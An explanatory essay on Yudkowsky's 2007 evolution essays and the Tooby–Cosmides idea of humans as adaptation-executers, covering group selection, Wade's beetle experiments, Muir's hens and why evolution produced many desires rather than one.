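# Yudkowsky's essays on humans as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers

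## Where the phrase came from: Tooby and Cosmides on evolved minds

The phrase "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers" means that living things act on inherited dispositions that once helped their ancestors reproduce, and do not choose their acts in order to reproduce. Contraception is the everyday example. People want sex because natural selection favoured animals that left more surviving descendants, but few people want as many descendants as possible. A couple who use a condom get what they wanted, and don't mind that the sex won't pass on their genes.

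The phrase owes much of its popularity today to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In November 2007 he published a series of essays about evolution on the blog Overcoming Bias, which later became part of a large collection called the Sequences. One of them, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, uses the line as its epigraph and applies it to the human taste for sugar and fat. Yudkowsky writes there that nobody who set out to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. He took the line from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who did much to found evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a set of mechanisms produced by natural selection.

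### Selection, adaptation and inclusive fitness

Natural selection happens when organisms differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that lead to more copies of themselves become common, and their rivals become rarer. An adaptation is an inherited feature that exists because it helped ancestors' genes spread. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) point out in *The Past Explains the Present* that winning the lottery may leave someone with more children, but it isn't an adaptation because past selection did not produce it.

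A gene can spread through its bearer's own offspring, and also when its bearer helps relatives, who are more likely than strangers to carry the same gene. Biologists therefore speak of inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism's genes spread into later generations through its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the arithmetic in 1964. A gene for helping a relative can spread when C < r × B, where C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that a gene in one has a copy in the other through common descent.

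For full siblings, r is one half. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own, and her sister raises three more as a result. Half of three is 1.5, which is more than the one chick she gave up, so genes for that kind of help become more common. If her sister raises only one extra chick, the benefit is just 0.5, and those genes become rarer.

Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, treat the inequality as a limit on what can evolve, because selection cannot favour a mental program for helping kin that systematically breaks it. The bird needs some way of telling a sister from a stranger and an inclination to help under certain conditions. Both can be quite crude, and she does not have to calculate the inequality herself.

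### The passage of 1992

The famous line appears on page 54 of Tooby and Cosmides's very long 1992 chapter, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. The chapter mainly attacks what they call the Standard Social Science Model, the view that only culture can explain culture and that the mind contributes little beyond a general capacity to absorb it. They propose replacing it with an Integrated Causal Model, in which evolved information-processing mechanisms generate part of culture's content. On pages 54 and 55, they turn to a narrower disagreement with fellow Darwinians about whether a Darwinian should explain a person's acts as attempts to raise her fitness.

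In Tooby and Cosmides's account, selection preserved some mechanisms and discarded others over many generations. A living person inherits the mechanisms that survived. Her behaviour on a given day results from those mechanisms and their response to her surroundings, and evolution influences it in no other way. Selection, they write, cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and fit her behaviour to it. If her behaviour does suit the situation, that is because the mechanism was a good one and the situation resembles those in which it evolved. They think this happens frequently, "but by no means always". They conclude that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers".

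Tooby and Cosmides compare behaviour to digestion in their 1987 paper. Selection gave animals teeth, enzymes and an absorbent gut, and digestion is the result of these parts working. They see behaviour the same way, as the result of the mind's machinery running. Some of that machinery pursues goals, but they expect those goals to be immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant.

Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan, who is salting her eggs. Someone who practises what they call fitness teleology (explaining individual acts as attempts to raise fitness) asks how this increases Susan's fitness. An adaptationist asks what evolved salt preference, if any, lies behind the act, and how it fitted the body's need for salt and how available salt was in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages in which humans lived as hunter-gatherers. The adaptationist's question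 has an answer even if the salt is bad for Susan, whereas the fitness teleologist can't explain a harmful act without finding a hidden benefit.

On some kibbutzim, Israeli communal farms, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from early childhood, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism that dampens attraction between people who were close companions in early childhood. Among hunter-gatherers such companions were often siblings, so the mechanism reduced inbreeding, but on the kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners. A researcher who assumes that the avoidance must be beneficial can always think of some benefit (Tooby and Cosmides' tongue-in-cheek example is that strangers may be easier to deceive) and can keep testing such ideas without ever finding the mechanism.

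This account relies heavily on the ancestral environment, the conditions in which a species' adaptations were selected. Tooby and Cosmides use the term to mean a statistical summary of the conditions relevant to a given adaptation, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they mattered for reproduction, rather than a specific place or date. The summary therefore differs from one adaptation to another, as it does between the eye and language.

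### Why they thought a fitness-maximizing mind impossible

Tooby and Cosmides also make a stronger claim in the 1992 chapter: a goal like "maximize your fitness" is "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system", meaning anything that works by processing information. They had been more definite in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I* (1989), where they called a psyche that works as an inclusive fitness maximizer impossible even in principle.

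Cosmides and Tooby give most of the reasons in their 1987 paper. They imagine a mind with one all-purpose rule, to do whatever maximizes inclusive fitness, which they simplify to the number of grandchildren a person has by the end of life. The creature must decide whether to eat fruit or feces. It cannot live two lives and compare them. It could watch its neighbours, but it would have to wait two generations to count their grandchildren, and the neighbours' lives would differ in many ways besides diet. A creature that finds the smell of feces disgusting gets the right answer at once, but it is no longer using the general rule. Feces don't smell bad in themselves, since dung flies are drawn to them, so the disgust amounts to specific knowledge that selection supplied.

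A person whose mind had no built-in sense of what is relevant would also have too many options to evaluate. When a tiger charged, they would have to consider turning a cartwheel or filing their toenails along with running away. Unlimited time would not help much, because what counts as an error varies from one part of life to another. It is an error to have sex with a sibling, to refuse a sibling help that is valuable and easy to give, or to visit a sibling while carrying a contagious disease. The only sign of failure that covers all of these is having fewer grandchildren, which comes too late to guide the choice.

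In 1990 Tooby and Cosmides added a more abstract argument. Every decision rule depends on cues, things an organism can detect now that predict something it cannot. Being raised together once predicted being siblings, but on the kibbutz it did not. A rule that maximized fitness in every possible environment would have to cope with all such changes. But across all possible environments every cue occurs equally often with every outcome, so no cue carries information, and a rule without information can only choose at random. Donald Symons, an anthropologist on the same side of the dispute, wrote in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that such an all-purpose rule would be like a chess program that consists only of the instruction "win".

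These arguments work against a mind that starts with only the goal, but they are much weaker against one that also has a good deal of knowledge. A working chess program does aim at winning, in a reasonable sense, but it also has the rules of the game, a way of searching through moves and a way of judging positions. And no actual mind has to succeed in every possible environment. Tooby and Cosmides have a partial answer, which is that nobody can observe future fitness at the moment of acting, so a planner must rely on cues that went with fitness in the past. Yet an adult who knows where babies come from can work out, without any ancestral cue, that contraception will leave her with fewer children. The arguments do support the claim that selection was very unlikely to build a mind around the bare goal of fitness. They don't show that such a mind is impossible "in any computational system",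 and Yudkowsky, who adopted the phrase, did not make that stronger claim.

*The evolution of domain-general mechanisms in intelligence and learning* raises a related objection, that general-purpose learning can also serve evolutionary ends by picking up new and lucky associations with cues in the environment. Tooby and Cosmides had allowed in 1989 that some general mechanisms may exist beside the specialized ones, but they argued that general mechanisms could not be the whole of the mind. A general learner still needs something to count as success, such as sweetness or relief from pain, and the number of its descendants cannot fill that role.

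### The case for expecting adaptive behaviour

The opposing camp consisted of other Darwinians, including the biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologists William Irons and Paul Turke. They expected much human behaviour, including modern behaviour, to track fitness, because people adjust very flexibly to their circumstances, often in ways that make reproductive sense. In a 1979 passage that Symons quotes, Alexander denies that culture precisely follows the interests of the genes and claims only that, historically, it has done so "much more closely than we might have imagined". Turke proposed consciousness as the mechanism. He argued that it lets people play out social scenarios in advance, and that it evolved to deal with the new situations that culture keeps producing.

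Some evidence suggested that human instincts still helped people reproduce. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than men of the same age who had not. A study of Tibetan families found that marriages of one woman to several husbands raised reproductive success under certain local conditions. The human population had also grown from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years.

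Symons did not dispute the numbers, but he denied that anyone could learn about the mind from them. He observed that people who step out of the way of oncoming trucks presumably have more children than people who don't, but nobody would study vision by counting those children. He argued that it is a tautology to infer from adaptive behaviour that people have some machinery for producing adaptive behaviour. He also doubted that the behaviour was very adaptive. People in industrial societies can see from ordinary couples with large families that they could have far more children than they do, but they choose not to. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the Hutterites, a North American religious community that averaged more than ten children per family without other people showing much interest in how they did it.

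Symons also cites fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half of whose men smoked tobacco and cannabis. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two and walked back, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers ended up poorer, and poorer men were less likely to marry. This is a problem for anyone who expects behaviour to maximize fitness, but Symons treats it as useful evidence about which chemicals act on the brain's reward machinery.

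Tooby and Cosmides attribute population growth to better food production and public health. Those two successes are large enough to hide almost any number of failures elsewhere, so population growth doesn't show whether a particular mechanism still performs its original function.

The low birth rates of rich countries count heavily against the strongest form of the opposing view, which Austin Hughes stated most clearly in 1987 when he wrote that people can read their social surroundings and determine "with reasonable certainty" which strategy will maximize their inclusive fitness. They count much less against Alexander's claim. If people execute adaptations, their behaviour should still track fitness closely wherever conditions have not changed much, and how much they have changed must be settled case by case. The two camps also agreed more than their rhetoric suggests. Tooby and Cosmides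 criticize Irons for going straight from evolutionary theory to modern behaviour, but they quote with approval his 1983 remark that evolution produced a conscious striving for "intermediate goals" such as a good diet. They even call promising a suggestion by Turke that explains low fertility the way they wanted, by a misfiring adaptation. Turke suggested that prosperous women who live far from their relatives may feel poor, because the mind gauges resources partly by the size of the local family network.

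### Two objections to the programme

Turke complained that nobody can observe the past in which these adaptations supposedly formed. Tooby and Cosmides replied that organisms are records of that past. Eyes show that there was light, and immune systems show that disease mattered. They admit that it sounds circular to infer the past from adaptations and adaptations from the past. They answer that each species has hundreds or thousands of adaptations, so researchers can check inferences from one against inferences from another. This is persuasive for eyes but less so for mental traits, where researchers may not agree on what the trait is.

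The biologist Richard Lewontin went further. In a passage that Tooby and Cosmides quote, he suggested that human cognition may be a side effect of brain growth, which selection may have favoured for other reasons. Tooby and Cosmides answered that selection is the only known process that systematically keeps changes because they work, and that other evolutionary processes could produce something as intricate as an eye only by a miraculous coincidence. Even the critics accept that the eye is an adaptation, and it is a psychological one because its function is to process information.

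The reply is sound for vision, but jealousy and a taste for salt each need their own evidence of design. If Lewontin were right about much of the mind, "adaptation-executers" would be a poor description of people, but "not fitness-maximizers" would still be accurate, because there is even less reason to expect a by-product of brain size to be aimed at spreading genes.

### Yudkowsky's use of the line before 2007

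Yudkowsky had known the line for at least five years when he wrote his essays. On 8 August 2002 he quoted it, with the page number, in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for discussing future technology. The thread was about whether brains are built to cooperate. In *Re: Psych/Philo: Brains want to cooperate*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that altruism may have evolved because it contributed to fitness, but that this does not make it a "cognitive subgoal" of reproduction, so someone who helps a friend is not calculating the effect on their descendants.

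*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a much longer work from the same year, draws on the same chapter. Its abstract places the design of general intelligence within Tooby and Cosmides's Integrated Causal Model. Yudkowsky later recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he had believed he was writing about AI when he was really writing about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. The volume it was commissioned for did not appear until 2007, the year of the blog essays.

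## Evolution without a designer, and the group selection example

Yudkowsky's November 2007 essays begin with natural selection and later turn to the minds it produced. In *An Alien God*, he complains that many people who accept evolution treat it as a general source of purpose in nature, so that "evolution did it" can explain any useful feature. He argues that a theory that explained toaster ovens as easily as trees would be worthless, because a theory's strength depends on what it rules out.

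Yudkowsky takes his first example from the biologist George Williams, who noted in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes have rattles for people's benefit. A rattle does warn hikers, but hikers who avoid a bite don't pass on rattlesnake genes, so the benefit to them can't explain why rattles became common. Snakes with better rattles must have left more copies of their genes than snakes with worse ones. Perhaps large animals stopped treading on them, or dogs attacked the noisy tail instead of the head.

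Foxes look well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits look well designed to escape foxes. A single designer would have no reason to do both, any more than an engineer would give a toaster one part to bring current to the coils and another to block it. Yudkowsky explains that each breeding population has its own evolution. Fox genes become more or less common among foxes, and rabbit genes among rabbits, and neither process favors genes for benefiting the other species.

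The same reasoning explains much of nature's cruelty. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. A gene that made this death painless would neither help nor hinder reproduction, since these elephants no longer breed, so selection does not spread such a gene. Yudkowsky writes that "there's no one to argue with" on the elephants' behalf.

Natural selection also cannot plan ahead. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells lie behind their nerves, which have to pass back through the retina and so leave a blind spot. Other animals have evolved retinas that face the right way, so a better arrangement is possible. But no single mutation could both turn the cells round and reroute the nerves, and an animal with only half of the change would be blind. Every animal in a line of descent has to survive and breed, so evolution can't go through versions that don't work yet, as an engineer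 can.

Yudkowsky concludes that people make bad predictions about evolution when they decide how they would have arranged nature and then look for a reason why that arrangement would raise fitness. The reason may sound convincing, but the prediction came from what they wanted, and selection works in a completely different way. An engineer, for instance, would have made lettuce taste delicious to anyone who was getting fat. But calories were reliably scarce for human ancestors, so genes for loving calories spread.

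Most of this is textbook biology. The claim about how people get it wrong is more open to dispute, and Yudkowsky supports it with an example of professional biologists getting it wrong.

### Foxes that spare the rabbits

*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (7 November 2007) discusses the idea, held by Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee, J. L. Brereton and others before the mid-1960s, that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They attributed this restraint to group selection, a change in gene frequencies that occurs because some groups survive or multiply more than others. Sinervo (1997) sets out Wynne-Edwards's reasoning in *Levels of Selection*. Groups that strip their food supply die out. If some groups carry genes for restraint, they die out less often, and restraint spreads even though each restrained animal leaves fewer young than it could.

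The usual objection is that a cheat can invade such a group. Suppose most foxes in a valley hold back and one does not. The cheat's larger litter can eat the spared rabbits too, so the cheat's genes become more common in the valley with each generation. Restraint can win only if its benefits go mainly to other foxes that carry the genes for it.

Yudkowsky states the requirement as C/B < F_ST. This is Hamilton's inequality with F_ST in place of relatedness to a particular relative. C and B are still the altruist's loss and the recipients' gain in offspring. F_ST measures how far the population is divided into genetically distinct neighbourhoods. He defines it as the average relatedness between a randomly chosen animal and a randomly chosen neighbour, where a neighbour is any animal that benefits from the altruist's restraint.

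Suppose a vixen raises one cub fewer than she could, and the rabbits she spares let her neighbours raise four more cubs between them. C/B is then one quarter, so restraint spreads only if the neighbours are on average more closely related to her than half-siblings. If they gain only two cubs, they have to be more closely related to her than full siblings. If her neighbours are no more like her genetically than foxes in general, F_ST is zero and no benefit is large enough for restraint to spread.

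Yudkowsky also reports a computer simulation in which altruists lose 3% of their fitness, and a group made up only of altruists is twice as fit as one made up only of selfish animals. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the animals that die. Under these conditions, both types persist. If the groups have 50 members, or the loss rises to 6%, the selfish type takes over. If the benefit is halved, the selfish type either takes over or becomes a large majority. Once the loss goes above 10%, altruism needs groups of about five to persist.

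Giving up a large share of its cubs would reduce a fox's fitness by far more than 3%, so foxes look like a poor candidate for group selection. But Yudkowsky says the observations mattered more than the mathematics, because predators did not restrain their breeding and their populations often crashed. He gives no details and admits he has forgotten which species the dispute was about.

Animals sometimes have fewer young than they could for another reason. A bird may leave more surviving offspring from four big eggs than from eight small ones, in which case ordinary individual selection favours four. Several readers of the essay offered such cases as examples of group selection, and others pointed out that the bird gives up nothing by laying fewer eggs.

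### Wade's flour beetles

The essay uses as evidence an experiment that Michael Wade published in 1976 as *Group Selections among Laboratory Populations of Tribolium*. Wade created in the laboratory the conditions that seemed too extreme to occur in nature. For each treatment, he kept 48 separate populations of flour beetles, each started with 16 adults. Every 37 days he counted the adults and chose which populations would supply the founders of the next set.

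Wade bred from the largest populations in one treatment and from the smallest in another. In the control treatment, each population founded one successor, so beetles still competed within each population, but no population could found more successors than another. In a fourth treatment, he picked the parent populations at random.

Group selection worked quickly. Within three or four rounds, the selected populations differed greatly from the controls, at times by more than 200%. The controls also changed under individual selection alone, with their average population size falling from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. Wade then measured fecundity, development time, body weight and cannibalism to find out how the treatments had come to differ.

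Yudkowsky reports that adult beetles in the populations selected for small size "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". He calls this "massively obvious in retrospect" and says such selection would not favour beetles that restrained their own breeding. He told the beetle story again in the 2008 essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith could not find this result in the paper that Yudkowsky cites, and he found nothing there about female larvae. He had looked for it while writing about what he calls Yudkowsky's "deep atheism", a distrust of nature that goes further than disbelief in God. In Wade's table, adults from the small-population treatment ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls did, and at about the same rates as adults from the large-population treatment.

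He is right about the averages, which puzzled Wade as well. On average, the beetles selected for small populations matched or beat the controls on every component that should make a population large, but their populations were much smaller. Wade found the explanation when he examined each population separately. The populations differed significantly on five of the nine traits he measured. In some, the beetles were more cannibalistic than the controls, while in others they took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. Wade concluded that the response varied because "there are many ways to achieve low population size".

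So Yudkowsky presented one of several outcomes as if it were the only one. Nothing in the paper supports the detail about female larvae. Wade's table shows no significant variation in sex ratio between populations, which is hard to reconcile with some of them preferring to eat female young. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may have had a different paper in mind. Wade did publish a longer one in 1977, *An Experimental Study of Group Selection*, but the essay cites only the 1976 paper. Cannibalism in this beetle does differ by sex, but the difference is in which adults do the eating. Flinn and Campbell found that over four days adult females ate about seven eggs and adult males about two, while larvae ate twelve.

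The correction weakens part of the essay's lesson. Yudkowsky said that selecting for small populations would not produce restrained breeders, but some of Wade's populations did evolve lower fecundity, which is the only kind of restraint a beetle can show. This result does not support Wynne-Edwards's idea that predators restrain their breeding, because Wade chose the winning populations himself. He also founded each new population with 16 beetles from a single parent population, so inbreeding and chance made the populations differ from one another far more than neighbouring groups of foxes would.

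The more modest point still holds, and Wade's explanation supports it. He selected for an outcome and left open how the beetles would reach it, and some did so by eating the young. Anyone who had predicted restraint because it was the pleasant way to keep numbers down would have been right about some populations and wrong about others. The controls would have been a better example of nature's indifference for Yudkowsky to use. Wade had not selected those populations for anything, yet their adults ate eggs and larvae at a higher average rate than adults in either selected treatment.

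In a comment headed *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, one reader argued that the experiment proves group selection, since the populations stayed small, whatever the method. The reader is right about group selection as a process. But the older biologists had predicted a particular trait, and they did not expect populations to stay small because adults ate the young.

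### The dispute over multilevel selection

Some biologists think that the rejection of group selection in the 1960s went too far. They usually speak of multilevel selection because, as their critic Steven Pinker explains in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, they accept that selection acts on individuals and add that it also acts on groups. In a comment on Pinker's essay, Tooby called the rejection of the older group selection ideas the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin. He criticised, among others, the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who had explained warfare and male supremacy as a form of population control that group selection favoured.

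The economist Barkley Rosser raised the modern case for group selection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Rosser edited the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, which had published a special issue on multilevel evolution in January 2004. Its contributors included mathematical population geneticists. He agreed that Williams had been right about Wynne-Edwards, who did not know the conditions group selection requires. But theorists had since worked out those conditions, and Rosser thought early humans might be the most important example of group selection, because people punish free riders.

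Yudkowsky replied, correctly, that he had mentioned the revival in the essay. The essay says that anyone who ignores neighbourhood structure will get the mathematics wrong, and that evolved enforcement changes the situation entirely. He added that no mathematical geneticist could reject group selection in principle, because the equation behind it, devised by George Price, is a tautology. For any population, it splits a change in a trait into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them. He wanted to know whether the part between groups is ever large enough in nature to matter. The two men agreed about Wynne-Edwards but disagreed about how often the conditions hold.

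Williams had held much the same view. David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson, two leading defenders of group selection, quote him as accepting that only selection between groups could explain an adaptation that serves the group. But he denied that such adaptations exist. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (1994) similarly asked for an example of a trait that lowers an animal's inclusive fitness but raises its group's fitness, and said he knew of none.

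That test is very demanding and perhaps impossible to meet. Inclusive fitness already counts the help that goes to relatives, and the members of a successful altruistic group tend to be related. Wilson (2017), *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, opens with a passage reporting that many biologists now regard kin selection and multilevel selection as equivalent, since either method gives the correct change in gene frequency. If they are right, part of the dispute is about which method of calculation to use. The remaining factual question is how strong selection between groups has been in a given species.

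There is a good deal of evidence that group selection can be strong. Wade and colleagues in Chile and the Netherlands reviewed nearly 3,000 articles and found 280 studies that documented selection at more than one level, according to Indiana University's *IU biologist's landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026). They left out theoretical models and studies that merely suggested group selection. They also acknowledge that studies finding no group effect probably went unpublished. The 280 studies are enough to reject the claim that group selection never happens, but they are much less informative about how often a costly sacrifice for unrelated neighbours evolves in the wild, which is what the restrained predators needed.

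House mice provide a natural example that involves no sacrifice. Sinervo explains that a male with one copy of a gene variant called the t-allele passes it to 85–95% of his sperm, instead of the usual half. The variant therefore spreads, even though males with two copies are sterile. Richard Lewontin proposed in 1962 that group selection helps limit this spread, because a small local population can die out when all its males are sterile, which eliminates its copies of the variant.

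David Sloan Wilson also argues against simulations like the one Yudkowsky cites. In *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, published by Prosocial World, he points out that the early models assumed one gene for altruism and another for selfishness. Under that assumption, groups that start with many founders hardly differ from one another, so selection between them has little variation to act on. Real groups can become different because their members interact in complicated ways. Wilson and his student William Swenson put six grams of the same well-blended soil into pots of sterilized soil and grew plants in them. They then used the soil from under the largest plants to start one line of pots, and the soil from under the smallest to start another. Over several rounds the two lines diverged, although the pots had started out almost identical.

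This result weakens the simulation as a general guide, since the simulation's thresholds depend on how it represents altruism. The result is less relevant to foxes, because a soil community contains hundreds of species of microbe and the experimenters did the selecting. So Yudkowsky's conclusion about the restrained predators seems sound, but his broader estimate, that selection between groups can rarely overcome selection within them, is more open to challenge than the essay suggests.

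### Breeding hens

Yudkowsky returned to artificial selection on 19 November 2007 in *Conjuring an Evolution to Serve You*. A breeder who wants more eggs may make the farm as a whole do worse by breeding from the hens that lay the most. Hens live together in cages, and the top layer in a cage may owe her position to pecking the others, in which case the breeder is selecting for aggression along with egg-laying. Yudkowsky compared this with the energy company Enron, which ranked its employees against one another and dismissed those at the bottom.

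The essay draws on the work of William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University. In Wilson's account, Muir selected for egg production in two ways, by breeding from the best hen in each cage and by breeding from every hen in the best cages. The first method lowered production because it selected the hens that most suppressed their cage-mates, and after six generations the birds were attacking and killing one another. The second method raised production by 160% over the same number of generations. Indiana University's summary adds that deaths in the group-selected line fell from 68% in the early generations to under 9% by the sixth.

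Each of Muir's cages held sisters, so some biologists call the result kin selection. Wilson answers that the hens were sisters under both methods, so kinship can't explain why the methods gave different results. He is right, but by his own account kinship also made the experiment work, because housing sisters together put most of the aggressive hens in some cages and most of the peaceful ones in others. By Yudkowsky's inequality, restraint among full sisters can spread if it reduces a hen's own reproduction by less than half of what it adds to her cage-mates'. Wild foxes would probably face a much stricter condition.

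Muir's hens support Yudkowsky's warning that selection may produce the measured result by unwelcome means, but they also show that the means can be welcome. When Muir counted each hen's eggs separately, a bird could win by keeping her neighbours from laying. That behaviour made her cage lose once he counted eggs by the cage. Selecting whole cages produced calm birds that let one another live, which is about what a kind-hearted person would have hoped for.

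## Why evolution produced many desires instead of one

Natural selection preserved whatever kinds of mind left descendants, just as a breeder who selects hens by counting eggs gets whatever kind of hen lays many. Between 11 and 13 November 2007, Yudkowsky published three essays about what such minds want and why they so rarely want as many descendants as possible.

### The taste bud and the screwdriver

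In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, the earliest of the three essays, Yudkowsky separates four things that people confuse when they say what something is "for": its cause, shape, consequences and meaning. A screwdriver's cause is a designer who imagined a screw and a turning handle. The tool itself contains only its shape, so a Phillips screwdriver won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Its consequences may include a cut hand. Its meaning depends on who is holding it. Yudkowsky imagines a murderer who buys the screwdriver as a weapon and drops it, and a child who picks it up and uses it as a chisel.

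The cause of a taste bud is a long line of ancestors who had children, not a designer. In Yudkowsky's example, Adam liked sugar, ate an apple and had children, as did Barbara and Charlie, and after 2,763 generations (an illustrative figure) everyone carried the gene variant. The taste bud's shape is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reward circuitry. It makes the eater want more food like the last mouthful, but doesn't itself obtain any food. In a rich country, the consequence is that people plan to get chocolate, eat it, put on weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children. Yudkowsky leaves the meaning of eating chocolate to the eater. He likes it himself, and would be happy for someone to redesign either the chocolate or his biochemistry.

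Yudkowsky gives no data for the last steps in that chain, from weight to dates to children, but his argument depends only on two facts: the taste for sugar persists where extra calories no longer help, and no craving for scarcer nutrients has replaced it. Some readers of *Thou Art Godshatter*, the last of the three essays, said they could feel whether they were short of protein or fat. Another reader replied by citing a review of experiments on rats, which found that animals, especially omnivores, often fail to choose the best diet for themselves.

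Yudkowsky also rejects summarizing his view as the claim that modern people do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society. That summary still treats people as pursuing fitness, only in a past environment. People choosing sweets don't work out what would have suited their ancestors, who had no chocolate anyway. They like chocolate because it contains sugar, which their taste buds respond to.

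### Why brains learn from rewards

Such a taste bud raises the question of why animals find sugar rewarding when selection acts on reproduction. Yudkowsky takes this up in *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (13 November 2007), where "protein" means brains and "DNA" means evolution. A male squirrel that eats a nut today may father young months later, but first he has to digest the nut, store some of it as fat, live through the winter on that fat and find a mate. No squirrel can picture that chain, but natural selection could still favor eating nuts because squirrels that ate well left more young. Selection takes hundreds of generations to spread even a simple improvement, though, and nut trees don't last that long, so a squirrel needs a brain to remember where they are.

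The brain can learn quickly only from results that arrive quickly. A bird learning to fly can notice right away which wingbeats make it lurch, but it would learn far too late if it had to wait to see which ones led to more eggs. So selection produced brains that repeat whatever led to a reinforcer, an event the brain treats as a reward, such as tasting sugar. A squirrel doesn't think about how calories lead to offspring. It finds calories rewarding because, over many generations, squirrels that did so left more offspring.

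An animal that could foresee consequences accurately would not need to wait for rewards. Yudkowsky calls a system that chooses actions by predicting their results a consequentialist, and he cites a 1970 experiment as evidence that some other animals do this too. The experimenter locked food in the last of five transparent boxes, with the key to each box locked in the one before it. A second series of five boxes did not lead to food. Chimpanzees offered the starting keys to both series learned to pick the right one, which means working backwards from the food. Yudkowsky thought no animal outside the primates could do this, but a reader named crows, octopuses, and dolphins and their relatives as counterexamples. Even if the reader is right, planning through five transparent boxes takes far less foresight than predicting how a meal will affect the number of one's grandchildren.

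### How one criterion became many desires

Humans can reason about reproduction, which makes it harder to explain why evolution left them wanting sugar and sex for their own sake. *Thou Art Godshatter* explains this in four steps.

1. Reward learning came long before reasoning. For millions of years, animals repeated what had felt good, and none of them could foresee that a youngster eating fat now would survive the winter.
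2. The rewards sat close to behaviour and far from fitness. An animal has only to notice that apples taste good and work out how to get more of them off the tree. Selection added other rewards in the same way, for building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings, forming alliances and winning arguments.
3. When human ancestors began to reason about many different subjects, they reasoned about how to get the rewards they already had. This was a much smaller change than a rebuild. A human engineer would have scrapped the rewards and given the new reasoner a plain statement that fatty food and sex usually raise fitness. Evolution could no more do that than turn the retina round.
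4. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness until the twentieth century. Biologists have only recently understood such causes of reproductive success as reciprocal altruism (helping those who will help in return). A creature that set out to maximize its fitness without this knowledge would, Yudkowsky says, "fall flat on its face".

Yudkowsky calls the result "godshatter", a word from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which a superintelligence crams its knowledge and patterns of thought into a human brain. In Yudkowsky's use, the "god" is evolution and the fragments are human desires. He writes that evolution's single criterion "did not successfully quine". A quine is a computer program that prints its own code.

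The fourth step is the weakest, because ancient people knew that sex led to pregnancy even though they didn't know Hamilton's inequality. One reader of the essay observed that couples have timed sex to avoid pregnancy, or used withdrawal, for as long as there have been written records. A simple desire for as many surviving children as possible would have served fitness fairly well without requiring any modern biology. Its absence has to be explained by the third step, that evolution already had working rewards and no easy way to replace them.

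### Whether a fitness-maximizer is possible

Yudkowsky disagrees with Tooby and Cosmides, who thought a mind with fitness as its goal was probably impossible. He thinks a "pure reproductive consequentialist" is possible in principle, but that evolution could not produce one. Such a creature would be born with the concept of inclusive fitness and a library of strategies for raising it. It would have sex only to conceive and would stop eating sweets once they became harmful. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and then kill herself.

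People sometimes told Yudkowsky that a creature whose only desire was to maximize its fitness would starve, because it would have no separate urge to eat. He answered that it would eat as long as it knew that starving prevents reproduction. He also argued that if aimless investigation had helped its ancestors leave more descendants, the creature would investigate aimlessly as long as it knew this, without needing curiosity.

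The best argument on the other side is that people could not get that knowledge from their own experience. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, ask how a woman could learn how much to help her brother. Suppose that if she helps him, she will have two fewer children and he will have three more. Her brother shares half her genes, so his three count as one and a half, and by Hamilton's inequality she should refuse. Her mother is equally related to both of them and gains three grandchildren for the two she loses. Her brother gains even more. Both will therefore urge her to help, and she will see nothing in her own lifetime that shows they are wrong.

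So she could not learn the rule from experience. But she could still be born with it, since Cosmides and Tooby say that natural selection can detect such relationships by "counting up" results over thousands of generations. Like their earlier arguments, this one works only against a mind that starts with nothing but the goal, and Yudkowsky's creature starts with far more.

Two economists tested the question with a mathematical model. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, imagine an agent who can accept or reject an option, such as a meal that is risky to reach. Success means surviving to reproduce. Its true probability is p if she accepts and q if she rejects, so she ought to accept whenever p is greater than q. She has only estimates of the two, p′ and q′. If success is worth 1 to her and eating is worth y in itself, she accepts whenever

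y + p′ − q′ > 0.

With y at zero, she cares only about success. Suppose that after several good years she estimates her chances at 0.90 if she eats and 0.92 if she doesn't. She skips the meal. But famines are more common than she inferred from those years, and her true chance without the meal is 0.86, so skipping it was a mistake. If she had enjoyed eating enough to make y equal to 0.05, the sum would have been -0.02 + 0.05 = 0.03, and she would have eaten. If her estimates were always correct, though, the pleasure could only make her choices worse. For example, she would eat even when her chances were 0.90 with the meal and 0.93 without it.

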